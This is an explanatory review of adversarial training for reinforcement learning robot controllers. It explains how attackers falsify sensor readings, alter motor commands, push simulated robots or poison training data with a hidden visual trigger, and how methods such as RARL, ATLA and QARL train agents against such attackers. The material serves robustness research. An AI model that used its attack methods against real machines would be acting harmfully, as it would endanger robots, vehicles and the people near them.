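# Adversarial training for reinforcement learning agents and the danger of collecting attacked data

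## Reinforcement learning agents and the attacks made on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, vehicles and energy systems. Such controllers can be fragile, because a small sensor error, or a push that never occurred in training, may be enough to bring down a robot that normally runs well. One remedy is adversarial training, in which an attacker, usually software that the engineers run themselves, interferes with the agent while it learns so that it practises under the disturbances it may meet later. This requires running the agent while something is making it fail, which is harmless in a simulator but may be harmful on a real machine.

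### A running robot

Half Cheetah is a simulated two-dimensional robot on which researchers often test new methods. It has a front and a back leg, with a motor at each thigh, shin and foot, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page in the manual for its Gymnasium library of test environments.

The state, s, is the position and velocity of every part of the robot at one moment. The observation, o, is what the sensors pass to the agent. For Half Cheetah, this is 17 numbers: the height and tilt of its front end, the angles of the six motorised joints, and nine velocities. The distance the robot has covered is part of the state, but the default observation leaves it out. The action, a, is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each motor.

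Every twentieth of a second, the agent receives an observation and outputs an action, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward, r. The reward is the forward speed in metres per second minus an effort penalty of one tenth of the sum of the squared torques. A robot running at 5 metres per second with every motor at half its limit receives a reward of 5 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 4.85 for that step. If it moves backwards at 1 metre per second with the same effort, the reward is −1.15.

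The policy, π, is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. In Half Cheetah, it turns 17 numbers into six. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation. Others output a normal distribution for each torque and sample from it. A rollout is one run of a policy, recorded as observations, actions and rewards. A rollout of Half Cheetah lasts 1,000 steps by default, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

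Training aims at the highest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of one that arrives now. Two functions then describe the prospects of an agent that follows π:

V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s

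Q(s, a) = the same expected sum, when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones

Suppose Half Cheetah is in mid-stride, with its front foot about to land. V is the policy's expected return from that state. Q is about the same as V for the torques the policy would normally apply, but lower for torques that fold the front leg under the body, because the robot then pitches over and loses speed for many steps. Q therefore ranks actions by their long-term effect on reward, which makes it equally useful for training and attacking an agent.

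### Where an attack can enter

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that alter what the agent observes from attacks that alter how the environment responds.

An observation attack falsifies the agent's sensor readings without changing the true state, so it does harm only if the false readings change the agent's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong satellite position and drives into a wall.

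An action attack changes the policy's output before it reaches the actuator. For example, the network outputs a torque of 0.4, but the motor receives 0.2. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, Look-Ahead Action Space, which spreads its changes over the components of the action and over successive time steps.

The attacker can also act on the physical world by pushing the robot's torso or changing its mass or the friction of the ground. The sensors and motors still work correctly, but the same torques produce a different movement.

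Finally, in an environment with several agents, the attacker can be one of the others. It only moves its own body, and the victim observes these movements correctly but still fails in response. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours this approach and describes monitoring and overwriting another system's observations or rewards as highly impractical. That is a fair objection when the attacker is an outsider with no access to the machine, but *BadWAM* (2026) studies an attacker who intercepts the camera image on its way to a robot's policy and substitutes an altered one, without access to the network's internals. False observations can also occur without an attacker. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) lists measurement error and sensor noise alongside intercepted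 signals. An engineer who expects no sabotage may therefore still want to know what the worst possible sensor error would do.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts rewards and the policy itself as targets. Tampering with rewards works only during learning, since a finished policy takes no reward as input. It is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting what an agent learns from. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), for instance, the attacker plants a visual trigger in a small fraction of a mobile robot's training data and aims for a policy that behaves normally on clean observations. Poisoning differs from attacks on a running agent, but adversarial training can make the two look alike because it also puts attacks into the training data. Unlike a poisoner, who wants to damage the agent, the trainer adds them to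 prepare it for trouble after its release.

### The attack budget

An attacker who may report anything at all can ruin any policy, so experiments set a limit. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, define the permitted false observations ô as those within a distance ε of the true one:

B(o) = {ô : ‖ô − o‖ < ε}

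This is a ball of radius ε around o, where ε is the attack budget. The usual distance is the largest change in any single reading, so the ball is a box centred on o.

In experiments on simulated robots, the budget normally applies to normalised readings. The software normalises each reading by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a budget of ε = 0.1 permits a shift of up to one tenth of a standard deviation. For example, if the angle of Half Cheetah's back thigh has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, a true angle of 0.30 radians becomes 0.60 after normalising. The attacker may report anything from 0.50 to 0.70, which corresponds to 0.25 to 0.35 radians, an error of at most about 3 degrees. If the forward speed has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, the attacker may misstate it by up to 0.2 metres per second.

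The attacker can shift all 17 readings at once, each by up to ε = 0.1 in whichever direction does the most damage, and can choose new shifts at each of the 1,000 steps. If ε instead limited the straight-line distance between the true and altered readings, an attacker who moved all 17 equally could move each by only 0.1/√17, or about 0.024.

Xiong and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. One of their policies earned roughly 4,000 points when not attacked and −38 under the most damaging attack. A run ends when the robot's torso drops too low or tilts too far, according to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes tests on the four-legged robot Aliengo, reports that a larger ε led to lower reward, lower speed and more failures under every attack method tried.

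### What each kind of observation attack needs

In a random noise attack, the attacker draws a random point from the ball without knowing anything about the agent. The attack is weak because 17 independent errors will rarely line up in the most harmful direction.

A gradient attack on the policy needs the policy network. Xiong and colleagues call it the opposite attack, and Zhang and colleagues the maximal action difference attack. It looks for the false observation that pushes the action as far as possible from the one intended:

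choose ô in B(o) to maximise ‖π(o) − π(ô)‖

The attacker calculates how a tiny change in each reading would alter the action, moves the readings in the direction that alters it most, brings them back into the ball if they have left it, and repeats. At the starting point, where ô equals o, the distance and its gradient are both zero, so the method of Zhang and colleagues adds a little random noise to move away from that point. For policies that draw their actions from bell curves, the formula gives more weight to torques that the policy normally holds steady. The attack is limited because a large change in the action is not necessarily bad for the agent.

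An attack through Q removes that weakness. It needs the policy network and an estimate of Q, and makes the policy choose an action of low value:

choose ô in B(o) to minimise Q(o, π(ô))

The true observation goes in the first position because the robot is still where it was; only the policy receives the false one. An earlier version, by Pattanaik and colleagues, used the false observation in both positions. Zhang and colleagues found in their 2020 paper that the corrected form was more successful.

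Some training algorithms produce a Q function, but others, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only V. Zhang and colleagues devised the Robust Sarsa attack for agents trained without a Q function. The attacker lets the agent run undisturbed, collects its observations, actions and rewards, and fits a Q function so that its value at each step matches the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. A penalty keeps the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly. On a one-legged hopping robot that earned 3,168 points unattacked, the attack reduced the score to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. Even a perfect Q function can misjudge the effect of an attack, because it assumes the agent will carry on undisturbed after the current action, whereas a real attacker can strike again at the next step.

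A learned attacker takes repeated strikes into account. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train a second neural network by reinforcement learning, as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and puts out a change to the readings.
2. The software cuts that change back to the budget and passes the false observation to the agent.
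3. The agent acts on it, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state.
4. The attacker receives −r as its own reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the attacker, and the cycle starts again.

The attacker needs no access to the agent's network, which it treats as part of the environment. Because it learns from whole runs, it can do less damage now in order to do more later. In theory, every fixed policy has a strongest attacker, and this procedure approximates it.

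With ε = 0.15, Zhang and colleagues measured these averages over 50 runs of a Half Cheetah policy trained with PPO:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,117 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 5,486 |
| Gradient attack on the policy | Policy network | 1,836 |
| Attack through Q (Robust Sarsa) | Policy network; Q fitted to undisturbed rollouts | 489 |
| Learned attacker | Runs of the agent under attack | −660 |

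A total of 7,117 means a speed of a little over 7 metres per second. Under the learned attacker, the robot runs the wrong way. The comparison somewhat favours the last two attacks, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for each and reported the most damaging. But tuning is unlikely to explain the gap of several thousand points between these attacks and random noise.

An attacker can also choose when to attack. Xiong and colleagues attack only when V falls below a threshold, for instance when a running robot is already close to falling, so they need fewer false readings to do damage.

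### Attacks on records and attacks learned from live runs

The gradient attack needs an observation and the policy, and the attack through Q also needs a Q function. Both alter one observation at a time. An engineer can therefore let the robot run undisturbed, save its sensor observations, and compute a false version of each one later, so the robot does not act on the false versions. Xiong and colleagues call this offline sampling and use it to build the training data for their defence.

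Such a file is not enough to train a learned attacker like that of Zhang and colleagues. Each update requires the reward and new state that followed when the agent acted on a false reading, and the file records only what followed the true one. The engineer can compute which torques the policy would have applied, but cannot tell from the file alone where the robot would have landed. That requires running the agent under attack, in a simulator or on the robot itself. Xiong and colleagues also class the enchanting attack among those that need such runs. In this attack, a planner works out a sequence of harmful actions and the attacker then crafts readings to induce them.

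The distinction between these attacks is whether the attacker gets feedback from the victim's own failures while preparing, not whether it learns. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares without such feedback, learning entirely from recordings of safe behaviour, which may even come from a different controller. It builds a stand-in for the victim's policy and a model of the safety limits, then uses both to search for a harmful false reading at each step.

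The same gap affects an agent that trains on the data. With attacked records, it sees the situations of an undisturbed run, each with a small error in the readings. In an attacked rollout, it also sees the consequences of the errors, such as a stumble, the bad landing after it, and further false readings while the robot is already off balance. The dispute over live attackers is about whether an agent needs practice in those situations to become robust, and whether that practice is worth the damage it can cause.

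## The case for training against a live attacker: forces and actions

The argument for training against a live attacker began with the gap between simulators and real machines, and concern about sabotage came later. Training a robot in the real world is expensive, slow and dangerous, so engineers gather data under a few conditions and the policy fails under others. Training in a simulator is cheaper, but the simulator's physics never quite matches reality. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed making policies robust to this mismatch by having a second neural network apply forces to the simulated robot while it learns. Much of the later work on live attackers builds on this method, known as RARL.

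### Model errors as forces

Pinto and colleagues start from an idea in control theory: an error in the model of a machine has the same effect as an extra force on it. Newton's second law shows why. Suppose a simulator gives a robot's torso the mass m, while the real torso has the mass m + Δm. In its horizontal motion, the real torso obeys

(m + Δm) × acceleration = force

which is the same as

m × acceleration = force − Δm × acceleration

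The real torso therefore moves as the simulated one would under an additional force of −Δm × acceleration. If the real torso is 1 kilogram heavier and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, this force is 2 newtons, directed against the acceleration. Similarly, a floor that grips more than expected acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion.

A policy that withstands any force up to some strength should then cope with a heavier torso or a rougher floor, even if the engineer does not know which of these errors the simulator contains. This generality is the argument's main attraction, because Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every way simulation and reality might differ. However, the attacker can imitate only errors that amount to forces at the points where it pushes, so it cannot imitate a faulty sensor.

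The worst-case view comes from H∞ ("H-infinity") control, a branch of control engineering. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives a simple form of it. In a linear-quadratic problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus a disturbance, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the input. If the disturbance is random noise, the engineer looks for the controller with the lowest average cost. If the disturbance is instead the most damaging one whose average squared size is at most ε, this becomes an H∞ problem. Morimoto and Doya brought this view into reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks.

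### The game between agent and attacker

At each step of RARL, the agent and the attacker both observe the true state s. The agent's policy π chooses an action a, the attacker's policy ν chooses forces b, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward r. The agent receives r and the attacker receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game. The objective is

max over π, min over ν, of the expected total of r(s, a, b)

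Read from the inside out, this scores each policy by its worst-case return and then picks the policy with the best score. At the solution, known as a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The effort of finding it exactly grows exponentially with the number of actions, so RARL approximates it by training the two networks in turn:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
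2. The attacker's weights stay fixed. The software records rollouts in which both sides act, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), updates the agent to raise the reward.
3. The agent's weights stay fixed. The software records new rollouts, and the same algorithm updates the attacker to lower the reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 100 iterations on the easiest task and 500 on the others.

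Every rollout in both phases is an attacked rollout.

The attacker has to learn because the most harmful push depends on what the robot is doing. In the inverted pendulum task, a moving cart must keep a pole upright. When the cart stands still and the pole leans, the trained attacker pushes the pole further over. When the cart moves fast and the pole is vertical, the attacker pushes in the direction of travel, so the agent can save the pole only by speeding up, which may take the cart out of bounds. A push the other way would do less harm because the agent could brake. Against Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attacker holds it back while it is in the air and lifts it when its foot is on the ground, which reduces its grip.

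Random forces would seldom produce these combinations, so the agent would mostly practise easy cases. An agent trained against a fixed attacker can learn to counter that attacker's particular patterns but remain vulnerable to all others.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On Half Cheetah the attacker could push the torso and both feet, on Walker2d both feet, and on Hopper its only foot. They trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points and compared them with policies that TRPO had trained without an attacker. With nobody attacking, the best policies earned these average rewards:

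| Task | TRPO without an attacker | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Training under attack raised nominal performance by 7 to 8% on Half Cheetah and Walker2d and lowered it by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four harder tasks. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from run to run, which suggests that part of the benefit came from fewer failed runs.

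To measure robustness, Pinto and colleagues first froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it. The RARL policies held up better, as one would expect when the new attacker pushes at the same points as the old one. The tests with altered physics are better evidence for the original argument because no attacker pushed the robot in them. For these, Pinto and colleagues trained the policies at standard settings, then changed the torso's mass and the floor's friction. The ordinary policies lost much of their reward when friction moved away from its training value, and the RARL policies lost less. When both settings changed at once, the RARL policies earned more than the ordinary ones on Half Cheetah and Hopper for most combinations. Practice against forces did carry over to errors in the model, but the tests used the same simulator with two settings changed, and none of the experiments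 included a physical robot.

### Attacks on the agent's actions

RARL's attacker needs a simulator in which it can apply forces at will. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) removes this requirement by having the attacker alter the policy's commands before they reach the motors. In principle, this method can be used on a real robot, because software already sits between the policy and the motors.

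They studied two kinds of action attack, each with a strength α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic attack, the attacker seizes control at each step with probability α and carries out its own action. In the blended attack, the motors always receive

(1 − α) × the agent's action + α × the attacker's action

Suppose α = 0.1, the agent chooses a torque of 0.4 and the attacker chooses −1. Under the blended attack, the motor receives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.26. Under the probabilistic attack, it receives 0.4 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 at each step, so in Half Cheetah the attacker takes control twice a second on average. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic attack to sudden shoves and the blended attack to a constant force, such as an unexpected extra weight.

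Tessler and colleagues proved that preparing for seizures of control is equivalent to preparing for the worst model in a particular set of wrong models, which makes the link between disturbances and model errors exact. They also proved that their training scheme converges to the equilibrium of the probabilistic game when the calculations are exact, but they acknowledge that this guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace exact calculation. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also studies the probabilistic game. In the blended game, the best policy may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

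They added the attacker to DDPG, an algorithm that learns a Q function and a deterministic policy. They chose the settings on Hopper and applied them to other MuJoCo robots, then tested the agents with changed masses and with some of the policy's actions replaced by random ones. On most robots, training against either attack beat ordinary DDPG, even when nothing disturbed the robot. Training against the probabilistic attack worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes in the settings of the blended attack could change the results radically. On the inverted pendulum, agents trained against the probabilistic attack did worse than ordinary ones.

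Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the attacker has to act while the agent collects data. They let the agent run undisturbed and introduced the attacker only when calculating updates, using the Q function to estimate how much an altered action would have reduced the return. With the blended attack, this preserved nearly all of the benefit, and live interference added only a little stability. With the probabilistic attack, the benefit required live interference as well. This is likely because blending at α = 0.1 shifts a torque by at most 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the agent has probably tried something similar while exploring. The probabilistic attack replaces the action entirely, and the new action can be so far from anything in the data that the Q function's estimate is unreliable.

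Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, calculated each attack instead of using a learned attacker. At each step, their software found the change within the budget that moved the action furthest towards actions to which the policy assigned low probability, then carried out the altered action. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft. On their reward scale, a score above 2.5 meant a landing with the engines switched off afterwards, 1.0 to 2.5 meant a landing with an engine still firing, and anything lower meant a crash or a flight out of the frame.

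Ordinary agents averaged 2.21 without attacks and 0.74 under attack. Agents that had trained under attack for 15,000 episodes averaged 2.21 and 2.39. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget that let the attack spread more evenly over the engines, and the trained agents averaged 1.74 without attacks and 2.00 with them. Oddly, the trained agents did slightly better under attack in both experiments, and they may have come to rely on the disturbance. Because Tan and colleagues used the same attack for training and testing, we cannot tell from their results whether the agents would withstand a different one.

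### Unstable games and impossible tasks

Training two networks against each other does not always converge. In a toy game, the agent picks a number x to make the product xy large, and the attacker picks y to make it small. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose both repeatedly take a small step at the same time, each in the direction that currently helps them, so that x rises by 0.1y and y falls by 0.1x. From (1, 0) they move to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2), and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% with every step. If they take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

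Training can also get stuck in poor solutions when neural networks play against each other. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, regard this as the central difficulty of RARL. They also cite a 2020 analysis by Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar, which found that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems. Control engineers have long known how to solve those problems, so the training procedure itself is at fault, not just the complexity of robots.

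An attacker that is too strong causes a different failure. Pinto and colleagues had already warned that an unreasonably strong attacker can always prevent the agent from doing its task, and Tessler and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their pendulum experiment. An agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows with two small examples that the agent may also learn the wrong lesson.

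In the first, the attacker hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, and the agent decides whether to try to fetch it. One cabinet is locked, and the agent loses points for a failed attempt. The attacker always uses the locked cabinet, so the agent learns never to try. In the second, the agent looks for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. It loses 1 point per step, up to 20 steps, and 15 points for stepping into the lava, which ends the run. The attacker learns to put the goal in the lava. Searching the platform now only loses points, so the agent learns to jump into the lava at once. Both policies solve the max-min problem, but they are useless when the bowl or the goal is within reach.

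### Moderating the attacker

The usual reply is to keep the attacker but restrain it. Lanier and colleagues penalise it for setting impossible tasks. Their method, FARR, counts an environment as feasible if some policy can earn at least λ in it, a threshold the engineer chooses. In the cabinet example, the attacker loses 500 points for using the locked cabinet, so it does better to choose an open one that is hard to reach, and the agent learns to always try.

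The software trains a separate agent in each proposed environment and checks whether it reaches λ, so the engineer does not need to know in advance which environments are feasible. On Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where the attacker chose how strongly and how variably the torso would be pushed, FARR agents remained robust in the feasible environments for every λ that Lanier and colleagues tried. Agents trained on the plain max-min objective faced conditions they could not overcome and failed to learn. FARR takes a lot of computation, and its attacker does not learn. The software draws candidate environments at random, which would become inefficient if the attacker had many more choices.

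Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, reward the attacker for leaving the task solvable:

attacker's reward = −w × the agent's return + (1 − w) × the best achievable return

A second agent, trained in the same attacked environment, provides an estimate of the best achievable return. Setting w = 1 gives the original game, while w = 0.5 makes the attacker look for situations where the first agent's return falls furthest below the best achievable.

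They also made the training a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy first and the attacker then responds, just as an engineer releases a policy before it is tested in the real world. Each update to the agent therefore accounts for how the attacker would respond. In a simulated motorway task, the agent had to merge while the attacker controlled another car's aggressiveness. When the game was zero-sum, the attacker learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane, and the agent learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With w = 0.5, the agent learned to merge and move straight on to the far lane to avoid the other car. On a spacecraft with delayed controls, w values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious and 0 left it fragile.

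QARL, a method from Reddi and colleagues, limits the attacker early in training with a temperature that controls how randomly it acts. The attacker pushes at random at very high temperatures and always chooses the most harmful push when the temperature is near zero. Training starts at a high temperature, which QARL lowers only as long as the agent's expected return stays above a set threshold. By the end, the agent faces the same fully competent attacker as in RARL, but it has already learned the task.

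Across 15 MuJoCo tasks with altered conditions such as mass and friction, QARL agents earned 48.7% more, and RARL agents 10.1% more, than agents trained without an attacker using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. When Reddi and colleagues gradually raised the attacker's maximum force instead of its competence, the agents did 3.3% worse than those trained with SAC. So an easy start does not help by itself, and how the attacker is weak seems to matter. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the attacker blew wind across part of the route. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg and withstood winds four times as strong as those in training, while RARL settled on a policy that did not solve the maze.

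All these methods adjust the attacker over the course of training or for a whole environment. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Schott, Gherbi and colleagues adjust the attack's strength at every step. In their example, an agent can recover from a strong attack in open country, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible. They therefore limit the attack so that the agent can still earn a fixed share of the return that the worst attack would take away. If the best possible return from some state is 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst attack, a share of 0.6 means that an agent adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

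A neural network learns to predict the return for each attack size, and the software finds the largest size the limit allows. It then draws the actual size at random from around that value, so the agent occasionally meets a harder attack. Schott and colleagues tested this on Half Cheetah by training an already competent agent for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training at random sizes made agents robust over a wider range, but using a share of 0.6 gave higher rewards at every attack size and without attacks. These experiments used three training runs per setting and covered only observation attacks, so the method's value against forces is still theoretical. The approach can also take a lot of practice, since 30 million steps at 20 steps a second would mean about 17 days of running under attack on a real machine.

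The most recent method, RACER, reduces the attacker's incentive to strike when the robot is already in trouble. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, published in September 2026, add a risk term R(s) to the game:

attacker's reward = −(r + R(s))

For a walking robot, the risk measure R grows as the torso sinks below a set height, leans or moves too fast. The attacker loses reward when it pushes the robot into riskier states. On the walking task, this penalty gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, and an attacker that struck harder in risky states severely disrupted training. This complicates the case for live attackers, because an agent seems to learn little from attacks that keep making it fall.

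RACER's other component deals with errors in the Q function. SAC trains two Q networks and relies on the lower estimate to avoid overoptimism. Under attack, the two networks drift apart, so the lower one becomes far too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared difference between them. They built both components on top of QARL and tested the finished agents against newly trained attackers, with five training runs per method (average reward ± standard deviation):

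| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but its lead is always smaller than the spread between training runs, and on Cartpole-Balance the methods are practically tied. QARL clearly beat RARL in the tests by Reddi and colleagues, but here it is slightly behind RARL on two of the four tasks. With only five runs per method, neither RACER's lead nor the order of QARL and RARL is reliable.

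## The case for training against a live attacker: falsified observations

An agent can correct for a stumble when an attacker pushes its robot, because it still observes the true state, but if the attacker falsifies its observations, it may not know that it is stumbling. The argument for training on falsified observations comes mainly from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which also introduced the learned attacker. They argued that part of an agent's weakness lies in its plan rather than its neural network, and that an attacker that learns alongside the agent can expose that part early enough to correct it.

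### The state-adversarial decision process

Theorists describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states S, the actions A, the rewards R, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities p. The number p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added a set B(s), which contains the false states an attacker may report when the true state is s. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP:

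(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

The theory assumes that an unaltered observation contains the whole state, so a false observation ŝ is itself a state. At each step, the attacker picks ŝ from the set B(s), the agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ), and the environment transitions from the true state s. The goal is a policy whose return is as high as possible against the attacker that lowers it most.

Such a policy can differ greatly from an ordinary good one. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy takes a fixed action in each state. The attacker reports every state as one that calls for a different action, so the policy earns nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something because its behaviour does not depend on the reading. They also proved that sometimes no policy that uses only the current reading is best in every state, since a change that helps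 in one state can hurt in another.

The problem becomes more manageable when one side stays fixed. If the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent and its environment as a single larger environment. The attacker's "action" is the false state it reports, its reward is −r, and its transition probabilities are

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = the sum over all actions a of π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

Suppose a robot stands just to the left of a staircase. Its policy never moves right when it reads its true position, but moves right with probability 0.9 when it reads a position one metre further from the stairs. An attacker who can misstate the position by one metre can therefore send the robot down the stairs with probability 0.9. A large penalty for reports outside B(s) keeps the attacker within its budget. The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can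 be used to search for the best attacker.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the attacker is fixed instead, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each observation gives incomplete information about the state. The agent's task is therefore harder than in RARL, where a fixed attacker leaves it with an ordinary MDP because it still observes the true state.

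In a POMDP, the best action usually depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor of numbered cells, and an attacker can misstate its position by at most one cell. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It then moves one cell to the right, so it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is 4, the robot must be in 3, 4 or 5. Only cell 5 fits both readings, so an agent with memory knows where it is, while an agent without memory has three possibilities.

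### Fragile networks and fragile plans

A neural network can turn a tiny change in its input into a large change in its output. A network playing the video game Pong, for instance, must work out the ball's position and speed from the image, and small changes to the pixels can make it get them wrong. One remedy is smoothing, which penalises a policy during training if its actions change sharply when its observations change by an amount within the attack budget.

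To show that this is not the only weakness, Zhang and colleagues built an agent with no neural network. It moves around a small grid, earns 1 point for reaching a target, and loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. They computed its best policy exactly and stored it as a table with an action for every cell. Without an attacker, the agent walks straight to the target.

They then let an attacker report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one, and computed the best attack. The agent now repeatedly walked into a trap and never reached the target. The table contained no errors, so the fault lay in the plan, which assumed every reading was true.

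*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with two bridges across a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. An agent with clear vision should take the short bridge, but in thick fog the wide one may be the better choice. Smoothing would make the agent walk more steadily on whichever bridge it chose. To choose the wide bridge in fog, it must account for how errors add up over the whole crossing.

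In the gridworld, Zhang and colleagues also used a POMDP solver to compute a good policy against the attacker. The resulting controller had eight memory states and earned nearly the full reward under the same attack. This is a strong result for memory, although the controller faced only the attacker it was computed for. Exact solvers cannot handle tasks as large as controlling a walking robot, so for those they used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning instead.

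### How ATLA trains an agent

Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), follows the same pattern as RARL but uses false readings instead of forces:

1. The agent's network and the attacker's network start with random weights.
2. The attacker's weights stay fixed. The agent runs while the attacker falsifies its readings, and the software records each false reading, the action that followed, the reward and the next false reading.
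3. PPO uses this batch to update the agent so that it earns more.
4. The agent's weights stay fixed, and the agent runs under attack again. This time, the software records the true state, the attacker's change to the readings, the negative reward −r and the new true state.
5. PPO uses this second batch to update the attacker so that the agent earns less.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends.

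The agent learns only from the false readings. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the true states for its updates, it performed worse.

As in RARL, the algorithm collects attacked rollouts in both halves of the loop, one batch for the agent in step 2 and one for the attacker in step 4. It never collects undisturbed rollouts.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, lists the agent's share of the standard set-up as 2,441 batches of 2,048 steps, or about 5 million steps. The published algorithm collects batches of the same size for the attacker, which brings the total to about 10 million. At Half Cheetah's 20 steps per second, that is almost six days of continuous running under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues also criticise the method for doubling the data needed and for having worked only with algorithms such as PPO, which learn from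 fresh rollouts. The attacker has to learn from runs of a fixed agent, but algorithms that reuse old data keep changing the agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested two additions to the basic method, memory and smoothing. For memory, they used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier inputs. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps, or five seconds of Half Cheetah's running.

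### What the 2021 experiments found

The experiments covered four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, which has 111 readings. The attack budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two. Zhang and colleagues used six kinds of attack:

- random noise
- an older attack based on the critic, the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy
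- the gradient attack on the policy
- the Snooping attack, which trains an imitation of the agent on 100 recorded runs, computes false readings that mislead the imitation and passes them to the real agent
- Robust Sarsa, with 30 different settings
- the learned attacker, with 100 to 200 different settings

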